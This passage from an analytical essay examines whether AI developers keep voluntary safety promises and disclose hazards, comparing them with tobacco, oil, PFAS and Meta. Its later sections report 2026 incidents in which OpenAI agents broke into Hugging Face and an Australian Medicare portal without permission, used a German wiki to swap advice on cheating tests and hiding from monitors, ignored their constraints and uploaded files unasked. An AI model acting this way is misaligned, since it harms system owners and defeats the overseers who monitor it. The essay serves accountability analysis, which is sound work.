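Precise wording and outside inspection raise the chance that a broken promise is exposed (*d*), and sanctions raise the firm's loss if it is (*s*). Suppose that keeping a promise costs a firm 10 and exposure would cost it 40. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the firm expects to lose only 4 by breaking the promise, so it breaks it. If inspectors raise that chance to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 20 and the firm keeps the promise. Precise wording also makes drift easier to spot by providing a settled standard.

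A company can also openly rewrite a promise it made to nobody in particular. It will keep such a promise only if keeping it hurts the company less than the embarrassment of rewriting it would. A single nuclear utility couldn't rewrite the standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but an AI developer can revise its own safety framework whenever its leadership agrees, except where the new laws on frontier models apply.

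### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent.

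Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These figures measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it kept the details private, which might be reasonable. Some signatories also largely don't develop their own models. Other commitments, such as the one to empower "trust and safety teams", were so vague that it is hard to say what would violate them. The White House had created no way to monitor compliance.

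The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. AI companies that were readier to make promises thus tended to have better disclosed conduct, whereas chemical companies that were readier to make them tended to have dirtier plants. Large developers also publish more about everything, which may explain part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues can't tell how much of this conduct the promises caused, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

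At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that were easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk became intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Mistral and Z.ai, which both signed the Seoul commitments, still had none in June 2026, some sixteen months after the deadline. The commitments set no penalty for this. Companies have been worse at keeping the more demanding promise not to proceed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

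### Grading the developers

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. On the index's scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Preparation for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
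| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers gave all five companies with a published framework a better grade for the framework than for their preparation to control the systems it covers. They complained that the frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has not named anyone with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold.

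The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much tighter control of AI, though it left the grading for the index to a panel of reviewers. The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators and worked mainly from public documents and companies' survey answers, and the institute couldn't verify those answers. A company that documented good safety practices poorly would therefore score badly. The index is better evidence of what companies have promised and disclosed than of what they would do with a dangerous model.

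### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. The policy consisted of conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to pause. In a later version, Anthropic summarised this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

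Anthropic (2026) published a list of ways it fell short during its safety policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The three-day delay counted as a breach only because the policy set a precise deadline. Anthropic also responded by changing the policy in October 2024, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

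In May 2025 Anthropic kept a more expensive promise by activating stricter safeguards for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. These included filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft. In the same month, it narrowed the standard for protection against theft to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the promise easier to keep just as Anthropic had to meet it.

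The promise to pause was also conditional from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an "escape clause" through the footnotes. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

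### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved many of the most demanding safeguards into the industry recommendations, which it does not promise to follow alone.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
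| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant rivals are demonstrably safe |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Not required | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
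| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A published roadmap of goals that are not binding |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The total risk depends on all developers, so if Anthropic paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

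Williams and Freund also argue that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause, the company has a strong reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic was close to facing that incentive. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

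The timing fits Anthropic's explanation, since a company learns how hard a promise is to keep as the time to keep it approaches. It also fits the simple rule that a firm rewrites a promise when *c* rises above *r*. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the model had not officially crossed the threshold.

### The critics' reply

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been public evidence that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and that publishing a report in which it called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would not get the same attention. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could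 have kept some easy-to-keep unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", since other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the new version of Anthropic's policy more favourably. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that it would break or reinterpret under pressure. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer explains in a structured way why it decided to proceed. Their defence of the rewrite is reasonable, but it implies that forecasters should never have given the 2023 promise much weight.

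### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its safety framework in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

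One rival without comparable safeguards is enough to trigger OpenAI's exception. If OpenAI has four rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. With eight rivals, it is 57 percent. Anthropic's promise to match safer competitors takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety, so one secretive rival is enough to keep the promise from applying. Anthropic also promises to delay while it has a clear lead, but only until it no longer believes the lead is significant.

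Developers want such clauses because restraint achieves little if rivals create the same risk anyway, which is also the reasoning behind the hold-back rule. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, a second model with the same weakness adds less danger than the first. The argument is much weaker when a model endangers people through its own actions, so a competitor clause that covers both kinds of risk excuses too much. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of how OpenAI had trained and contained them, and a rival's carelessness would not have made that accident less harmful.

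Anthropic has at least made the exception harder to use quietly. If the danger from rivals' models is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the chief executive can't approve the Risk Report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The company must also explain the comparison with its competitors.

### Later revisions and a pause nobody had promised

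Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its commitments about competitors required a pause. But it also narrowed some internal scrutiny. Version 3.0 had given unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 guarantees them to only 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.4 was still current on December 2.

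In August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at just under twofold. On November 9, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the remaining threshold for automated research, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in its share prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

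The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it reached such a threshold without the required safeguards. The new one mainly requires more reporting, more safety research and, if a Risk Report is heavily redacted, outside review. Anthropic declared the threshold met after the consequences of doing so had become much lighter, which supports the argument about incentives. The prospectus may also have encouraged candour, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, and that is a stronger sanction than any in the policy itself.

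Anthropic still lost some trust by dropping the promise. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its commitment to pause look more binding than it was, and this may make people less confident in its new commitments. Several reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had voluntarily done something like what it had stopped promising to do, although the pause concerned only general release and the old promise covered both training and deployment. The pause still shows that a missing pledge can mislead a forecaster, as a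 pledge can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards rules that he wants to see in law.

### Kept and broken promises

The pledges differ in several ways at once:

| Promise | Wording | Who checks | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut pollution under Responsible Care | No target | The company, then outside certifiers | High | No measurable benefit |
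| Prevent accidents under Responsible Care | Detailed practices | The company, then outside certifiers | Moderate, with savings on liability | Probably fewer accidents |
| Meet INPO's standards | Detailed | Inspectors, with a regulator behind them | High, but failure also costs money | Widely credited with safer plants |
| Publish a framework after Seoul | Clear, with a deadline | Anyone | Low | Leading developers did, Mistral and Z.ai did not |
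| Publish Anthropic's Risk Reports | Clear, with a schedule | Anyone | Low | Reports in February and August 2026 |
| Pause if Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate | Open to judgement | Anthropic | Potentially very high | Withdrawn before it applied |

Cost seems to predict the outcome better than wording or inspection alone. Certification did not measurably reduce emissions, and a clear deadline did not make Mistral publish a framework. INPO is the only scheme in the table that combines precise standards, outside inspectors and real penalties, and the only one that seems to have made companies do something expensive. Because this is a single case, we can't tell which of these features mattered most.

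Companies also choose promises they expect to keep. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. This is useful work, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. But it chose the goal, the deadline and the test, and judged for itself that it had passed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is stronger evidence of a kept promise, because anyone can see whether a report exists and METR could dispute its conclusions.

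A forecaster can rely fairly heavily on a developer's promise to publish or test something, but much less on its promise to give up a profitable model. A promise to give up a model deserves more weight if an outsider can verify that its conditions have been met and penalize the company for ignoring them. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can help with verification but have no power to impose penalties.

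Amodei believes that the labour market supplies some of the missing sanctions. He writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Researchers are scarce enough that they could punish a developer by leaving or refusing to join, and other developers did imitate Anthropic's early framework. But if the company that recruits on its reputation for safety drops a promise and still attracts the people it wants, its competitors learn that they can probably drop theirs.

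## Whether companies hide what their own research finds

Recruits, customers and courts can punish a company only for what they find out. Companies usually study their own products more closely than anyone else does, so they are often the first to learn of a hazard. When people accuse a company of hiding one, they may mean any of four acts:

- Denial: the company tells the public that a hazard it knows about is unreal or unproven.
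- Withholding: it says nothing false but keeps the finding to itself.
- Delay: it discloses the finding, but later than the people at risk needed it.
- Not running the study: it avoids finding out, so it has nothing to disclose.

These acts affect release decisions differently. A company that withholds a finding avoids outside pressure, but its managers still know about the danger. If it never runs the study, the managers don't know either, and their estimate of Carlsmith's *p* stays too low. A court can compare a public denial with internal papers, but a study that was never run leaves almost no evidence. Findings can also get lost between engineers and managers without anyone hiding them, as happened at Three Mile Island.

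### Tobacco and oil

In December 1953, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The public relations adviser John Hill convinced the industry's leaders that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and told the public in newspaper advertisements that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer. The companies had little to withhold then, because others had already published the main findings.

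Tobacco companies later had findings of their own. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal paper that nicotine was addictive. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. Philip Morris made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it closed his laboratory. In 1994 seven tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

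Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the papers, and the copies reached a researcher at the University of California in 1994. Lawsuits then forced the companies to publish millions more pages. But *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study based on those papers, notes that the companies still withhold some key documents by claiming legal privilege.

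Exxon's scientists warned their executives about "potentially catastrophic" global warming from 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 usable temperature projections in seven internal memos and five papers. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these.

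Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. They also compared warming with the change in the heat that greenhouse gases trap, so that a bad guess about emissions would not make a good climate model look inaccurate. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate.

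A vague forecast passes such a test more easily than a precise one, so the study also gave each model a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and a forecast no better than assuming no warming scores 0. Exxon's models averaged 67 to 75 percent, about the same as independent scientists' models.

This shows that Exxon's scientists knew as much as anyone, though nobody in 1982 could be sure the projections would prove right. Exxon published some of its climate research, so its main offence was denying the science in public. It exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models while its own scientists were using them successfully. Journalists uncovered the internal memos in 2015. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but others can check their comparison against the public temperature records.

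### Forever chemicals and Instagram

PFAS are industrial chemicals that repel water and oil and hardly break down. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, fabrics and firefighting foam. For *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) read 39 internal documents from 1961 to 2006 that the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont. They checked each document for six strategies that other industries had used to manipulate science, and compared what the companies knew with what scientists had published.

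PFAS manufacturers knew by 1970 that the chemicals were "highly toxic when inhaled". Gaber and colleagues found that the industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before similar findings became public. The industry's two most prominent strategies were suppressing unfavourable research and distorting public discussion.

A plaintiff's lawyer gathered these documents, so the collection probably overrepresents incriminating ones. Gaber and colleagues found no evidence in them that the companies had funded favourable research, although *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes other internal papers that set out a strategy to "command the science". The companies also made some findings public. In 1980 the medical director of 3M, the other large American manufacturer, published a study that showed the chemicals had built up in workers' blood but reported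 no ill effects.

The companies also left important questions unstudied. DuPont learned early that PFAS from one of its plants could contaminate local drinking water. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (2026) describes as remarkable how little such discoveries led either company to investigate the risks in depth.

American law already required chemical companies to report substantial risks, and in 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency pursued DuPont for failing to do so. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. The settlement included the agency's largest civil penalty at the time, but it amounted to about six days' revenue from the chemical involved, which earned DuPont about $1 billion a year.

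Meta's research on young people is more like AI research because it concerns software that the company can change at any time. In a 2019 internal presentation, company researchers said that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In March 2021 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the research he had seen showed social apps could be good for mental health. The Wall Street Journal published the internal findings that September, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving.

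Meta answered that the surveys were small and couldn't establish cause and effect. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems covered, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These are fair objections to the strongest headlines, but they don't explain why the public saw the figures only after a leak.

Another internal study was better suited to showing cause and effect. In 2020 Meta asked some users to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to a court filing by American school districts that became public in November 2025, the company then ended the project without publishing the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

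| Company | What it knew | When | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | Nicotine is addictive | 1963 | A paralegal's copies, 1994 |
| DuPont and 3M | PFAS are toxic | By 1970 | Lawsuits, from about 2000 |
| Exxon | Its products could warm the planet dangerously | 1977 | Journalists, 2015 |
| Meta | Many girls said Instagram worsened their body image | 2019 | A former employee's copies, 2021 |

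None of the companies in these cases volunteered its internal papers. The cases suggest what makes hiding findings easier, but they can't show how often companies do it, because a company that promptly publishes a bad result leaves no hidden papers to discover.

### When the finding threatens the product

A company is most tempted to hide a finding when it can't remove the hazard without losing the product. A cigarette without nicotine sells badly, and burning oil always releases carbon dioxide. The chemical stability that makes PFAS useful also makes them last so long.

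Many bad findings about AI models threaten developers less than the discovery that smoking causes cancer threatened tobacco companies. A developer that finds a model deceptive can retrain it or wait for the next one, and may even gain a reputation for careful testing. A finding that the usual way of training models makes them uncontrollable would be much closer to the tobacco case. No developer has announced such a result, so developers' willingness to publish one remains untested.

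Job losses already pose this problem, because many customers want to buy a model that can do a worker's job. In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left after the company became more reluctant to publish unflattering results. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied internally that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects.

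This evidence is limited because it comes mostly from a few people who were unhappy with the company. OpenAI had also published GDPval, a test of how well its models perform professional work, in September 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has openly predicted that AI could affect half of all entry-level office jobs within a few years, so the reported reluctance seems to be specific to OpenAI. Nobody has shown that OpenAI concealed a particular finding.

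### How many people know

A secret is easier to keep when few people know it. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it survives *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^(*n* × *t*).

If *q* is 1 percent, information known to ten people has a 90 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 13 percent chance of staying secret for twenty. If 500 people know it, the chance of it staying secret for one year is less than 1 percent. The Meta slides became public after about two years, partly because many employees could open them.

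AI developers are prone to leaks by this standard. Hundreds of people may work on a model, and many employees care enough about safety to speak out. California courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. People who move must still keep trade secrets, but they can tell a new employer what kind of problem to look for without handing over documents.

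However, a company can lower *q* for everybody at once. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

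Altman said that he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause and had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that contained similar provisions. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

In the example of 500 people, terms that cut *q*, each person's chance of disclosing the secret in a year, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the chance that it stays secret for a year from under 1 percent to 61 percent. These figures are invented and assume that people decide independently, but colleagues with the same shares and contracts may all stay quiet. OpenAI abandoned the terms within days of the report, so the employees who made secrecy difficult also defeated this attempt to enforce it. Until the report, however, former staff had kept quiet about the agreement itself.

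A developer can also restrict who sees a finding, as Anthropic did with its unredacted Risk Reports. This protects trade secrets, and the 200 employees guaranteed access are still a large group compared with those in the tobacco cases. But far fewer people could see the most sensitive evidence about a model.

### Lawyers and outside testers

American courts usually can't make a company hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. This rule lets people speak frankly to a lawyer, but it also gives companies a reason to send awkward research through the legal department. According to documents that former Meta researchers gave to Congress in 2025, Meta did this after Haugen's leak, suggesting that staff studying sensitive subjects involve lawyers and avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly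 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

AI developers have published much research that a cautious lawyer might have withheld. But lawsuits give them more reason to keep their findings secret. The states suing OpenAI cite its own admissions about Hugging Face, so its lawyers have good reason to want future investigations kept privileged. If courts punish companies only for what they admit, companies could become less willing to do the research that leads to admissions.

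Withholding a finding also achieves little if outsiders can discover it. They had trouble doing so with PFAS. Scientists often use a radioactive version of a chemical to follow it through the body, and Gaber and colleagues report that nobody sold one for PFOA, a common PFAS, until at least 1990. But anyone with an account can test a released AI model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

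This check works only after release, because outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites them, and the developer sets the terms. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, it limited them to events between July 7 and July 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The two groups received records from about 1,300 agents, including raw written reasoning, which is far more than any tobacco company volunteered, but they could not use these records to find out what had happened in other weeks.

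### The German wiki

For about two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site that anyone could edit, as a message board. The agents were supposed only to read the web, but they found a way to post. They swapped advice on how to cheat in their tests and hide from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

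The safety research group Nightingale reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published its findings on September 4. News reports put the number of posts at 15,000 to 18,000. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had noticed.

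*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not quite answer an accusation about executives. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

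OpenAI said that the wiki episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Both points are partly true. OpenAI had publicly described a similar improvised message board, which the agents used to organise the attack on Hugging Face. But the wiki belonged to somebody else, and a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a site's owners that its software has taken over their pages.

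OpenAI may have been more open with regulators than with the public. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report but would not say when it received it (Benton, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*). If the report arrived before the press coverage, OpenAI told the authorities about the incident while withholding it from the public.

### The Australian government data

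The Australian case has a more precise timeline, because the government published almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the main dates in Australian time:

- On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public.
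- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, having found it while reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed a government address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- On September 11, government staff noticed the email, and on September 15 they confirmed the weakness in the portal.
- On September 23, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach.

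OpenAI failed to detect the breaches during the 54 days before August 12, so it could not have disclosed them then. It then delayed disclosure for another 29 days. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. This motive is plausible, but it is a poor reason to leave the owner of a vulnerable system uninformed, because someone else could have used the same weakness during those weeks.

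OpenAI's public silence after September 10 is easier to defend, because the government had to repair the flaw first. The emails show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon repeated the apology before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon promised immediate notice of any further breaches and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported laws making reporting compulsory. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within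 a matter of days or sooner".

A delay of 29 days is far shorter than the decades in the tobacco and chemical cases, but a frontier developer may release several models in a few months, so a release decision can fall within even a short delay. Neither AI case depended on a document leak like the one that exposed Meta. The agents had left their messages on a public website, and the company eventually told Australia.

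### OpenAI's reporting scheme

On September 16, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company promised to track, investigate and disclose cases in which models act against their developers' intentions, such as by finding new ways to act without permission, coordinate with other models or escape oversight. It released six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. In another, an agent had uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, so that it would have a web page to cite.

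These findings are embarrassing, and outsiders mostly could not have tested the models themselves, so the scheme is evidence against concealment. But an analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) pointed out that the process is internal and voluntary. OpenAI decides which incidents qualify. It first identified four Australian incidents, but judged one too minor to meet its disclosure criterion because the agent's access seemed consistent with what the public could see.

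The tobacco industry's history is a reason to be wary of voluntary schemes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to avoid regulation. OpenAI's support for compulsory reporting is evidence against a similar motive, but its sincerity will be easier to judge when legislators propose a specific law with penalties.

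### Whether danger is good publicity

AI executives often talk about the risk of extinction from AI, whereas cigarette makers never advertised that their products caused cancer. In late 2025 Amodei warned that AI companies could repeat the conduct of cigarette and opioid makers if they were not open about the risks, according to Madhyamam's *Anthropic CEO warns AI industry against repeating tobacco and opioid playbook*.

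Kayser-Bril thinks such openness is a strategy. In his view, talk of future catastrophe distracts politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and implies that only the companies that build these systems can control them. He points out that several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a disaster at its own plants.

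If this is right, we would expect developers to be frank about hypothetical dangers and say much less about incidents that have already happened. OpenAI's conduct over the wiki fits that prediction, but its six misalignment reports and Anthropic's disclosure of its own models' break-ins do not, because they describe current failures that invite regulation and lawsuits. Telling Australians that an agent had broken into their health insurance system also seems unlikely to help OpenAI sell anything there.

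Warnings now seem to cost developers money. Jackson notes that investors have reacted badly to talk about model safety, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI cancelled a release. Developers also worry about looking self-serving. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that OpenAI kept a report on misbehavior by its long-running model off its main social media account because it feared people would dismiss the report as hype.

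Kayser-Bril is still right that warning about future dangers is no substitute for reporting current problems. An executive can sincerely fear human extinction and still hope that a recent break-in stays secret. How soon a company reports its own incidents is therefore better evidence of its candour than how gravely its leaders speak.

### What a worried employee may report

A company may disclose less than it knows, but its employees can report what it leaves out. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting certain dangers or violations, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken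 the law's other rules.

The employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give whoever used it monthly updates and bring reports to the company's directors at least every three months. This could help when information gets lost on its way up, as well as when someone deliberately hides it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

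The law leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who stumbles on a problem may not qualify, and neither do contractors or outside evaluators.
- A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Most of the incidents of 2026 were far smaller.
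- It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or tells the public.

Other Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency, so the largest gap in protection is for employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal. An OpenAI employee who wanted to expose the wiki episode would probably have been unprotected. Nobody was hurt, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered such events.

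SB 53's rules would have given the earlier leakers little more protection. Merrell Williams worked for an outside law firm and gave his copies to people who were neither regulators nor colleagues. The law would allow Frances Haugen's complaint to a federal agency, but the public learned about the documents because she also gave them to a newspaper. SB 53 makes it safer to tell the authorities about a possible catastrophe, but the public would still depend on those authorities to pass the warning on.

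## Whether rules arrive before or after the harm

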